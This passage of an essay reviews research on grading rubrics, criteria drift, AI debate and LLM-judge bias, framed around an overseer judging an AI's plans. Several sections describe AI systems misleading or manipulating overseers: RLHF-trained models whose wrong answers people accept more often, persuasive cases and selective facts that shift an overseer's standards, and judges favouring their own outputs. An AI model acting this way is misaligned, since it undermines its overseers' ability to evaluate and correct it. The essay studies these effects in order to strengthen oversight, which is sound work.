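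Rezaei and Lovorn's markers used their rubric badly, but Sadler makes the deeper objection that preset criteria fail even when markers apply them perfectly. He supposes that each piece of work on an open task, such as an essay or a design, deserves some "true" grade, even though the task has no single correct answer. He argues that scoring the work against a fixed list will often miss that grade because the list cannot contain everything that makes such work good. He calls this incompleteness indeterminacy.

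Suppose an essay on the Great Fire has no factual errors. It names the strong wind, the dry summer, the timber houses and the mayor's delay in pulling buildings down, and gives each cause a clear paragraph with evidence. The teacher has to award 9 on every criterion, for a total of 9.0. Yet the essay doesn't explain why the fire spread so far, because it doesn't show how the causes worked together. The wind could do so much damage partly because nobody had cleared a gap that might have stopped the flames. The teacher can see that the essay only lists causes, but under her own rubric she has to call it excellent.

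She could add a criterion for connecting the causes, but the next essay may connect them and fail in some other way. Sadler regards any list of criteria as only a sample. Published lists for written work commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 and says he could have found more. Under the strict test he proposes, a list is complete only if nobody can find outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but not of high quality. The Great Fire rubric fails both parts of this test. An essay that traces the whole disaster to the mayor's fear of having to pay for the demolished houses could be the best in the class, but it names only one cause, so it can score at most 6.6.

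Markers may also recognise qualities that they cannot describe in advance. Some of these qualities have no name yet, and Sadler thinks others may be impossible to put into words, so that people learn to see them only through experience. An expert reader would take such qualities into account, but they can never appear on a list.

Adding up scores also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, so an accurate, well-organised essay about the wrong fire would still collect points. A minimum score, such as the safety threshold the hospital might set, can prevent this. Criteria that affect one another are harder to handle. A fast change of the hospital's software is fairly harmless if the old system is available as a backup and dangerous if it isn't, but a weighted sum gives speed the same value in both cases. With six criteria, 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations might interact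 in this way, so nobody will write a rule for each.

When the total seems wrong, the teacher can either award the 9.0 and tell a pupil that a poor essay is excellent, or lower the grade because the causes are unconnected and break her promise to use only the published criteria. According to Sadler, markers commonly change the scores until the total matches the grade they believe in. He says teachers are reluctant to admit this to students or colleagues, though many will discuss it with researchers in confidence. He also cites a 1963 account of beginners who decide on the total first and then divide the points among the categories.

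An overseer who adjusts scores to fit a decision she has already made is overriding her rubric, but the result looks like an ordinary set of scores. If she has already decided on plan B, she only has to raise its safety score by a fraction of a point. Her weights and decision rule stay as she wrote them, so a colleague who compares the score sheet with the original rubric will find nothing wrong. The colleague would have to check the scores against the plan itself, which is much easier if the overseer has noted the passage that justifies each one.

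### The replies to Sadler

Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, object that several critics rely on anecdotes or personal experience, and ask researchers to investigate the limits of rubrics empirically. The objection partly applies to Sadler, whose observations about markers come from conversations with academics and who does not say how often the list and the overall judgment differ. One example, such as the Great Fire essay, is enough to make his logical point, but he lacks evidence that such essays are common enough to make rubrics worse than the alternative.

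Panadero and Jonsson found little empirical support for the main criticisms of rubrics, according to a summary in the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*. The summary adds that the remaining criticisms largely disappear if teachers use rubrics to help students improve their work rather than to grade it. That answer is sensible for schools, but an overseer who must accept or reject a plan is grading it, so those criticisms may still apply.

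A more serious reply is that a fluent essay can manipulate the marker's feeling that something is missing, which Sadler treats as a way of noticing quality. Before they had seen any rubric, the education students gave a higher grade to the essay that missed the question, so their overall impression had failed to detect a very obvious gap. They were not the experienced markers Sadler has in mind, but he accepts that holistic marking has serious faults. An excellent essay can lower the grade of the next one, and what a teacher knows of a student's personality can affect the mark. Markers may show racial or gender bias, or grow more lenient as they work through a pile. (People who grade AI outputs have a related problem, criteria drift, in which their criteria change as they grade.) Sadler concludes that traditional holistic marking is not good enough either, and calls for research on new forms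 of it.

After reading the AI's eloquent case for plan B, the hospital's overseer may feel that plan A "lacks ambition" but be unable to say what an ambitious plan would contain. The teacher is similarly dissatisfied with the list-like essay but can name the fault, and a colleague can confirm it by checking whether any sentence connects two causes. An AI can also manipulate an overseer by supplying faults to find in plan A, but someone else can at least check a named fault. Sadler could fairly object that this rule discards correct judgments that no one can put into words. That loss would matter a great deal in judging poetry but probably much less in judging hospital software.

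### How often departures improve the grade

Whether markers should follow a rubric or their own judgment depends on how often departing from the rubric makes the grade more accurate. Neither studies of agreement between markers nor surveys of their opinions can measure this. Bloxham's *Investigating assessment judgement in higher education* lists limited use of written standards, unreliable grades and the influence of biases among the main findings on university marking. Even if markers often depart from the standards, that doesn't show whether the departures make grades more accurate.

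The experiments that can check markers against known facts mostly show errors, such as giving credit for citations that do not exist or grading a story lower because of the author's race. But the researchers were looking for bias and did not test whether markers would notice a real merit that the rubric left out, so their results cannot show how often markers improve on a rubric by departing from it.

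The hiring research found that people who depart from a consistent formula usually predict less accurately. Sadler denies that the finding applies to grading, because the weights in a rubric are a matter of choice and there is no outcome to test the total against. He is right that this weakens the evidence, but it is not evidence for markers' judgment, and neither is their confidence in that judgment.

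A fair experiment would need some essays with an important strength or weakness that the rubric omits, and others that are fluent but empty. Markers would record their scores, then adjust the total if they wished and give a reason, and the researchers would count how many adjustments went in the right direction. A simpler test is to have two markers adjust the same essays independently. If they rarely change the same essays in the same direction, the changes are probably noise. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the changes are sound, since the same eloquent prose might have swayed both markers.

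An organisation that reviews hundreds of AI outputs a week could run the full experiment on its overseers, and on any LLM judges that use the same rubric, by mixing in outputs whose merits and flaws it already knows.

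## How criteria change when people grade AI outputs

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) saw people change their criteria while grading AI outputs, much as teachers often update a rubric while marking to reflect their pupils' mistakes. They named this criteria drift. Other researchers have since observed it, and some have built tools to support it. It is much less clear whether the later criteria are better than the earlier ones or only closer to what the AI tends to produce.

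### Nine developers and their criteria

Companies that build products on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot read every output. They often rely on short programs that check for faults, or on LLM judges, which are LLMs that grade AI outputs. Someone still has to choose the criteria for these checks.

Shankar and colleagues built a tool called EvalGen to help with that decision. An LLM reads the instructions given to the product's model and suggests criteria, which the user can edit. While the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, EvalGen generates several possible checks for each criterion, then keeps the one that agrees best with the user's marks. In a test on product descriptions, the researchers chose the criteria themselves, and the resulting checks caught 73 per cent of the bad outputs, compared with 49 per cent for a fully automatic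 tool. Both sets of checks also rejected 39 per cent of the good outputs. Two of the researchers also graded every output, so they may have known which criteria would work.

Nine people with experience building on LLMs then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Eight of them graded a model's attempts to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The standard instructions told the model to choose only those with an entry in a reference work like Wikipedia, and not to choose hashtags.

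Criteria drift took two forms, and the same five participants showed both. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to better fit the model's behaviour. For example, two of them had a criterion that the entries should be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output with an entry that was not one. After noticing that the number of proper nouns varied across outputs, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

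Examples also showed that participants meant different things by the same criterion. Every participant had a criterion against hashtags, but if a tweet contained "#Nike", one did not want the model to pick out Nike at all, while another only objected to the # symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which looked for the symbol, so it matched the grades of only one. This is a good reason to write an example or two next to each criterion, since the two participants would have disagreed about "#Nike" at once but could have discussed the word "hashtags" at length without noticing any difference.

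Another participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. An overseer who keeps to her recorded weights will sometimes have to give grades she disagrees with too. This is a drawback of pre-commitment, but it doesn't mean the earlier standard was wrong.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine criteria before judging outputs, and they doubt that more time would have settled the criteria. This agrees with Sadler's argument that any list of criteria is incomplete. But their study is weak evidence for such a strong claim, because nobody in it tried to write criteria before seeing any outputs. All nine participants looked over a table of the 100 outputs before opening EvalGen. Six then started from the LLM's suggestions, one wrote a single criterion before asking for suggestions, and two graded some outputs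 first. The study shows that criteria adopted in a few minutes change quickly, but careful people might have written criteria that lasted longer.

### From "all" to "most"

Relaxing the proper-noun criterion may have corrected a mistake. The standard instructions mentioned only well-known entries in a reference work, not proper nouns. Photosynthesis has a Wikipedia article but is not a proper noun, so a grader who insisted on proper nouns would reject some good answers. A grader who saw several such cases would be right to change the criterion.

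Alternatively, the model may have kept listing things like "lunch" and "traffic", and the graders may have tired of rejecting its outputs and lowered the standard until the model could pass. Shankar and colleagues do not report which entries prompted the change, so either explanation is possible. "Most" is also an odd correction. If entries like photosynthesis are fine, there is no reason to limit them to a minority, and a better criterion would be whether the entry has a Wikipedia article. If they are not fine, "most" allows one bad entry in every list of three. That might still be a reasonable tolerance for small errors, depending on how much an error harms whoever uses the lists.

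The change can have a large effect on the results. Suppose every output has three entries, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being a proper noun. Under "all", 0.8³ or 51 per cent of outputs pass. Under "most", outputs with exactly two proper nouns also pass, which adds 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 or 38 per cent. The pass rate rises from 51 to 90 per cent although the outputs are the same. A manager who sees only the pass rate would conclude that the model had improved.

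The direction of a change is a clue to whether a grader is giving in to the model's habits. If she adds a criterion because an output failed in a new way, she is probably not doing so, because the standard becomes harder for the model to meet. Relaxing a criterion is more suspect because it makes the standard easier to meet. This clue helps an overseer who has to accept or reject a single output, but it is much less useful when she compares two, because a new criterion that counts against the hospital's plan A also helps plan B.

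### What experts could write beforehand

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked people to write criteria before they saw any outputs. They recruited five dietitians with an average of twelve years of experience, five school mathematics teachers with an average of eight, and ten lay users. Half of the lay users had received nutrition advice and half had received help with their studies. Each participant worked on three tasks for an AI system. The nutrition tasks were to give advice on a breakfast cereal, on Crohn's disease (a chronic bowel disease) and on losing weight. The teaching tasks were to give a hint for a partly solved equation, give feedback on a student's mistake and explain quadratic equations.

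For each task, participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the instructions alone. They then spent about fifteen minutes reading three answers by different LLMs and could refine or add criteria as they read. Five LLMs, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also wrote criteria before and after seeing the same answers.

Before reading any answers, the experts wrote down much of what they would tell a client or a student. Dietitians limited added sugar, set minimums for protein and fibre, and calculated the largest acceptable calorie deficit. Teachers required feedback to identify the student's exact mistake, such as dividing instead of subtracting. Lay users cared more about plain language, layout and cost, while the LLMs mostly restated the instructions.

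The table adds up the counts that Szymanski and colleagues give for the nutrition tasks. It shows how many criteria the average participant wrote before reading the answers, and how many they added or revised afterwards:

| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9.6 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Guidance for the patient | 12.4 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
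| Clarity, format and tone | 0.4 | 7.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Dietitians wrote almost no criteria about clarity, format or tone until they had read the answers. But lay users wrote such criteria beforehand, so people can think of them without seeing an answer. The hospital's overseer could fill some of the gaps in her list by asking a nurse and a ward clerk for their criteria before anyone reads the plans.

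The experts' early criteria also included things the others missed. Beforehand, dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria requiring the AI to ask the patient follow-up questions, while the lay users and the LLMs wrote none. After reading the answers, dietitians wrote an average of only 0.6 more. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that such declines may have occurred because the concrete answers narrowed participants' focus. A simpler explanation is that the dietitians had already covered the subject, since criteria they left unchanged were not counted again in the second round.

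Graders wrote many of the later criteria in response to faults in the AI's answers. After one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a rule against both. Dietitians had already listed some diets to avoid, so she was applying an existing standard to new cases. Another dietitian required answers to call the sugar content "high", not "likely high", if it exceeded a stated threshold. These revisions look like learning, because their authors could have defended them to a colleague who had never seen the answers.

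### Criteria that follow the outputs

Other late criteria described features that the answers already had. After one answer began by saying that the cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian required answers to say right away whether a product is ideal. Experts also began to ask for bulleted lists and encouragement after reading answers that contained them. The lay users and the LLMs did much the same, so the three groups' criteria became more alike. Szymanski and colleagues call this convergence, and attribute it to a shared recognition of useful or well-structured content rather than deeper reasoning about the context. The convergence was only partial, as one LLM wanted an answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a measure of how fast a food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycaemic index".

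Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine criteria drift and how much is a reaction to the particular answers. They compare the second to overfitting in machine learning, where a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. For example, after reading the answers about the partly solved equation, one LLM required a response to identify multiplying both sides by 4 as the next logical step. That is one good hint, but a teacher might have accepted another. Requiring an early verdict on the cereal is less clearly overfitting. An early verdict probably helps a hurried shopper, and a dietitian could have required it for that reason even if she got the idea from the answer.

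People naturally revise their standards when they meet new information. Everyone in each field read the same three answers, and Szymanski and colleagues point out that this could push their criteria in the same direction. For example, graders who all read the same bulleted list may all decide that advice needs bullets. Agreement between graders after they read the answers is therefore weak evidence that the new criteria are right.

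Graders who take their criteria from the outputs are also likely to overlook anything missing from all the outputs. If none of the three answers had asked about the patient's eating habits, only someone who already expected the question would have noticed. This is a strong argument for writing criteria first, especially for LLM judges that derive their own criteria. In this study, the LLMs did not introduce criteria about missing or mistaken content.

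Szymanski and colleagues' study cannot show how much reading the answers changed participants' criteria, because no participants spent the extra time without reading answers or read different ones. In the second round, participants had fifteen more minutes and were explicitly asked to refine or add criteria. The business students in the earlier experiments by Bond and colleagues left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised, so participants would have changed some criteria anyway. The researchers also did not test whether either set of criteria leads to more reliable grades. They advise experts to write criteria before seeing any outputs and, if time allows, to review the outputs slowly afterwards. This advice is sensible, but it is not based on a measured improvement.

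### Tools that encourage revision

Some designers of grading tools accept that criteria will change and try to make the changes better. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which an LLM scores the user's rubric against a rubric for rubrics, whose criteria include how clearly the levels differ. Users can ask why their rubric received its score and have the LLM write an improved version, which they can adopt with one click.

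In an experiment, 36 people wrote rubrics for advertising copy and for student speeches. The 12 who used a tool called iRULER wrote rubrics that scored 86.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 79.7 for people who saw scores but no explanations and 78.4 for people who received general comments. An LLM judge gave these scores using the same criteria that iRULER had coached its users to meet. A more general LLM assessment also favoured iRULER, by about 6 points. Human experts checked the LLM's grading of essays in a related experiment, but not its grading of rubrics. The result shows that iRULER helps people write rubrics that an LLM rates highly, but nobody used these rubrics to grade anything, so it is unknown whether they would have produced better grades.

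Six other people used iRULER to write a rubric, apply it to a text and then revise it, which they did about twice on average. The rubrics' scores rose by 7.5 points and the texts' scores by 10.5, but there was no comparison group. The participants' remarks are more informative. One noticed that the criterion for organisation also covered grammar, and wanted to limit it to structure. This is a clear correction. If the rubric also has a criterion for language, the overlap counts grammar twice in every text, and the flaw is visible in the wording once someone points it out. Another participant found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time, and compared it to having their brain split in two.

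Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, go further and derive the criteria from the records being graded. Their tool, Attune, has an LLM compare pairs of records, such as essays or patient notes, and give reasons for preferring one. Attune builds a list of criteria from those reasons and assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. Users can then edit the criteria, change individual records' scores or request changes in a chat.

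Chopra and colleagues tested Attune on three sets of records that experts had already scored, and compared it with an LLM that followed a written scoring prompt. They also gave both methods the scoring guidelines that came with each set. The table shows how often the scores matched the experts' exactly:

| | Injured patients | School essays | Product searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring prompt, no guidelines | 36% | 12% | 54% |
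| Attune, criteria from the records | 60% | 18% | 56% |
| Scoring prompt with guidelines | 78% | 41% | 56% |
| Attune with guidelines | 86% | 58% | 62% |

Attune beat the scoring prompt in every column, but the middle rows matter more for the question of when to write criteria. A plain prompt with guidelines written in advance did much better than criteria taken from the records on two of the three sets, and equally well on the third. The comparison favours the guidelines, since the experts presumably followed them when they scored the records. Still, it shows that reading all the records is a poor substitute for knowing the standard.

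Eight experts also tried Attune on tasks close to their own work. Five added one or two criteria and five deleted one to three, mostly at the start. An emergency surgeon added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. Some participants tested the list by adding a criterion of their own, and felt reassured that the list was complete when no record met it. That inference is risky because, although a criterion that no record meets doesn't affect a ranking, it may matter most to an overseer who can reject all the plans.

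Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can find only qualities that the records exhibit. They also warn that the criteria come from post-hoc rationalizations, because the reasons an LLM gives for a preference may not be what caused it. An overseer who adopts such criteria could be judging outputs by reasons an AI made up after choosing a favourite.

Revised criteria need to be tested on material that wasn't used to revise them, as Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) did in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*. In their method, an LLM infers a rubric from experts' comments on particular passages, uses it to predict those comments, and revises it where the predictions are wrong. The researchers then tested the rubrics on texts they had set aside. An LLM judge scored from 0 to 10 how closely the predicted comments matched the real ones. Over nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric,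 4.66 with the first version and 4.93 after revision.

Most of the gain thus came from having a rubric at all. Only two of the nine tasks, research proposals and essays, used real reviewers' comments, and on those the revised rubrics improved the score by 0.42 and 0.73 points over no rubric. Setting texts aside guards against criteria that fit only the examples already seen, but not against a decline in the experts' standards across all the texts. If the experts had gradually come to accept a common fault and stopped commenting on it, the best rubric by this measure would allow the fault too.

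### Telling a correction from a surrender

Neither Shankar and colleagues nor Szymanski and colleagues deliberately varied the outputs to test whether people's criteria would change in response. For the proper-noun criterion, an experiment could do this with two sets of outputs that break the rule equally often. The entries that are not proper nouns would be good ones, such as "photosynthesis", in one set and useless ones, such as "lunch", in the other. Graders would write their criteria, read one set chosen at random, and then revise their criteria.

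Graders who relax the criterion because they have learned that it was too strict should do so mainly after reading outputs about photosynthesis, whereas graders who are giving in to the model's habits should do so about as often after reading outputs about lunch. A third group should spend the same time reconsidering its criteria without seeing any outputs, to show how many changes come from second thoughts alone. Forty graders per group would usually be enough to detect a large difference, such as 60 per cent relaxing the criterion in one group and 30 per cent in the other, but nine graders in total would not be.

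The experiment should also check whether the revised criteria work better. Someone who does not know which version is which could apply each grader's old and new criteria to the same fresh outputs from a different model. The researchers would compare the results with a standard that does not depend on the graders, for instance whether people who use the lists find the entries helpful. The possible results would mean different things:

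| Who relaxes "all" to "most" | Grades on fresh outputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly readers of the good exceptions | Better | Correction |
| Readers of good and useless exceptions alike | No better, or worse | Surrender to the model's habits |
| The group without outputs, just as often | Either | Second thoughts |

Mixed results are likely because graders may have a good reason to relax the criterion but relax it too far, as the word "most" may do. In that case, the fresh outputs would show how much the change helped, which can't be learned from counting revisions.

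The hospital's overseer cannot run such an experiment on a single decision, and she has no new plans to test her revised criteria on. She can still ask whether the output gave her a reason to change her criteria or only showed that the model did something different. The photosynthesis entry gives a grader a reason, because the grader can look up the article. A hundred lists that include lunch show only that the model tends to include it.

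The lists of names also came without arguments for their entries. To resemble the overseer's situation, the experiment would need another group, whose outputs pair the same useless entries with a fluent explanation of why ordinary nouns belong on the list.

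## Fixed rubrics against persuasive AI answers

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that this can make a model more convincing without making it right more often. In the study, people had a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts, or its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model did no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs.

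Fixed weights could not have helped these people, because their only criterion was whether the answer was correct. Their mistake was a score shift. Later experiments on persuasive AI use much stronger models, but most still have only one criterion, so researchers know more about how AI changes people's beliefs than about how it changes their standards.

### Persuasion through facts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

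Hackenburg and colleagues trace the advantage to the amount of information an AI can produce quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a similar finding by Lin and colleagues, whose AI agents persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Tailoring messages to the reader may matter less, since one team found it made AI messages significantly more persuasive but another found only small effects.

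AI therefore seems to persuade mainly by giving people new beliefs. But a change of opinion doesn't show whether a person's beliefs or standards have changed. A voter may come to support a new tax because she now thinks it would raise more money, or because she now cares more about the hospitals it would pay for. Giving people many facts about one consideration can also change their standards. If the AI gives the hospital's overseer thirty facts about the downsides of delay and two about patient safety, she may conclude that delay is the main issue, though none of the facts was about which issue matters most.

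The restricted AI was only as persuasive as the coached experts, which suggests limiting the length of the AI's case and giving each criterion the same space as a simple precaution. Fixed weights would complement this by keeping speed from counting for more just because the AI lists more facts about it. But a word limit would remove only the AI's advantage over coached experts, leaving it as persuasive as they are.

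### Judges who already hold a view

Researchers on scalable oversight have tested whether people judge better when two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a setup called debate. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer that is right about half the time. If judges answer the question before reading any arguments, researchers can see who changed their minds and in which direction.

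Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged whether claims about the disease were true. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With a single adviser, it slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The average hides large movements in both directions:

| The single adviser | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge correct at the end |
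|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and disagreed with the judge | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong, and disagreed with the judge | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| Right, and agreed with the judge | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong, and agreed with the judge | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

When an adviser contradicted them, judges changed their answers 75 per cent of the time if the adviser was right and 51 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Debate protected correct answers better than a single adviser did. Judges with mainstream views went from correct to incorrect in 8.6 per cent of debate sessions, compared with 22.9 per cent of single-adviser sessions. The results come from 896 sessions but only 68 people, so they are less certain than the number of sessions suggests.

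Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger experiment with 507 people on ten little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while accuracy with consultancy barely changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

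This is encouraging, but the judges in the debate condition started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points. Their final accuracy was only about 9 points above that of the judges who heard one adviser, a gap that chance could easily produce with roughly a hundred people per condition. Combining the verdicts of several judges, with more weight for the confident ones, gave the best result, 65.3 per cent. Across the debates, accuracy was 61.3 per cent overall, but 74.0 per cent among judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

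LLMs were less reliable judges of the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about the topic, its accuracy was 13 per cent before the debate and 8 per cent after it, so the debate pushed it further towards the belief. A model instructed to believe something may not behave like a person who really believes it, but the result suggests that debate will sometimes entrench a point of view that an LLM judge has been given in its instructions.

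The judges in both debate experiments had to decide which statement was true, so there were no weights for the arguments to change or for a rubric to fix. A fixed standard of evidence might have helped, as it seemed to in the child-care experiment, but neither debate experiment tested one. Someone judging COVID-19 claims could write down beforehand that a large trial outweighs a laboratory test and that she will ignore any citation she cannot check.

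### Seeing the AI's answer first

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who could check an AI's answer for themselves. Their 106 participants each worked on 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first gave a probability for each of two answers. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave new probabilities. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave final probabilities. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written for checking its own answer.

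The research questions did not help. Participants who had them were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants would have done as well by copying its answers. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, although it rose less than when the answer was right.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes, but rising confidence in wrong answers does not prove bias. Suppose a participant gives GPT-4's answer a 75 per cent chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research has a 95 per cent chance of turning up nothing against a right answer and an 80 per cent chance of turning up nothing against a wrong one. If she finds nothing, she should raise her confidence to 78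 per cent, even if the answer is wrong. The participants' own explanations are better evidence of bias. One found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer, concluded that it must be correct, and was ready to say 100 per cent.

That participant was using a decision rule, "accept unless something contradicts it", which favours whatever answer comes first when the subject is hard to research. An overseer could fix a stricter rule before she reads the AI's argument. The hospital's overseer might write that plan B's safety score stays at 5 unless she finds another hospital that has made the same change within a month without losing access to its records, so that a lack of evidence would not count in the plan's favour. She should also get her list of things to check from somewhere other than the AI. Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 had suggested for checking its wrong answers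 thought only 39 per cent were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Seeing an AI's grade first can also sway the people who review it. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a blog post on grading AI outputs, describes the common practice of showing a reviewer an LLM judge's score and asking her to confirm or correct it. According to the post, Agudo and colleagues (2024) tested showing people the system's judgment first and found that they usually agreed with it blindly, even when it was wrong. Developers who use the reviewer's corrections to improve the judge may be feeding its errors back to it.

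A reviewer who gives her score first avoids this, but only if she has some basis for the score. The participants in the confirmation bias experiment all committed to a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer, but they still deferred to it, presumably because most of them knew little about Lojban or the law of evidence. The blog post proposes instead that experts decide which pieces of information a good answer must contain and an LLM searches the answers for them. This is also a form of pre-commitment, provided the experts make their lists before they read the answers.

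### Criteria with and without locked evidence

Researchers can test fixed criteria more directly on LLM judges, because the same judge can grade the same texts with and without the criteria. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple ran this test on five small open models. The judges compared pairs of summaries of the same document. Most pairs were two paraphrases by one LLM with the same meaning. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. The researchers then labelled one summary as written by an LLM and the other as written by older summarising software. A good judge should ignore the labels, because they give no information about the text.

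The judges used one of three procedures:

- **No criteria.** The judge picked the better summary and briefly explained why.
- **Fixed criteria.** The judge had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before it picked one.
- **Proof before preference.** The judge first wrote notes on each summary under the same four criteria, quoting the passages that supported each note, and could not yet give a verdict. It then scored each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes, and added up the scores with equal weights.

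The table shows the verdicts of one judge, Gemma-2-9B, on 1,000 pairs, with the labels hidden and with labels shown:

| | Labels hidden: first / second / tie | Labels shown: "LLM" / "software" / tie |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 540 / 460 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| Fixed criteria | 97 / 63 / 840 | 680 / 105 / 215 |
| Proof before preference | 34 / 29 / 937 | 39 / 36 / 925 |

Without criteria, the judge picked the summary labelled "LLM" every time. The four criteria helped it recognise ties while the labels were hidden, but once it saw the labels, most of the ties turned into wins for the "LLM" summary. With proof before preference, the labels barely affected its verdicts. The other four judges showed the same pattern, although without criteria, the two that favoured the "LLM" label least chose the other summary in 14 and 25 per cent of their verdicts.

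Tapwal and colleagues also made one summary in a pair longer or more confident in tone, without changing its content. Without criteria, the change moved 4 to 11 per cent of verdicts towards the altered summary. With fixed criteria, it moved 8 to 14 per cent, so the criteria made the judges easier to sway. With proof before preference, it moved at most 2 per cent.

Criteria may have made things worse by giving judges a way to justify their biases. A judge that prefers long summaries can call them complete, and one that prefers a confident tone can call it fluent. Similarly, the students gave a fluent essay points for citations it didn't have.

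The fixed criteria also constrained the judges less than the method section implies. That section describes weights for the four criteria, but the printed instructions only name the criteria and ask which summary is better overall, so the judges could weigh the criteria differently for each pair.

Proof before preference adds quotations, scores, equal weights and a ban on new evidence, and the experiment cannot show which of these causes the effect. The procedure fixes the evidence before the verdict but after the judges have seen the labels. That makes it easier to copy, because an overseer who has already read the AI's case can still write her notes, hand them to a colleague and score the plans from the notes alone.

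It is hard to interpret how often the judges changed their verdicts after a label correction. They saw false labels, decided, and then saw the true labels. They changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 per cent of cases with or without criteria, and in 5 to 22 per cent with proof before preference. But Mistral-7B without criteria picked the same summary in all 1,000 pairs, both under false labels and when it saw true labels from the start. It is therefore very unlikely to have been following the labels when it changed 76 per cent of its verdicts after the correction. It may have taken the correction itself as a hint that its answer was wrong. The paper also describes the effect of false labels inconsistently, as negligible in one place and strong in another.

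The judges had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers tested only summaries and reported no confidence intervals. A judge that calls nine pairs in ten a tie is also hard to sway simply because it rarely picks a winner. Ties are correct when the summaries are equivalent, but anyone who wants to use the procedure should first check that it still picks the better answer when the difference is clear.

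### Judges that grade their own work

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether criteria that leave nothing to interpretation remove the remaining bias. Twelve LLMs graded their own outputs and those of other models against criteria that a computer program can check, such as whether an answer contains commas or whether code passes a particular test.

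The main measure is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures, divided by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. A judge that passes 4 per cent of its own failures and 2 per cent of theirs has a ratio of 2. On the programming tasks, 8 of the 12 judges had a ratio reliably above 1. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct, but it also had the highest ratio, at about 20. On the instruction-following tasks, most ratios were just above 1, and only two judges had a ratio reliably above 1.

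One explanation is favouritism. Another is that a model that misunderstands a problem when it writes code will probably misunderstand it again when it grades that code. Either way, the overseer gets a grade that misses the model's own errors, so the AI system that wrote the hospital's plans should not score them, however precise the rubric.

Vaguer criteria leave more room for self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points on a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by people. The right grades are unknown, so they used the majority verdict of five judges as the standard. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication or emergency referrals than for those about accuracy, and stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit. Having several judges from different companies vote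 reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

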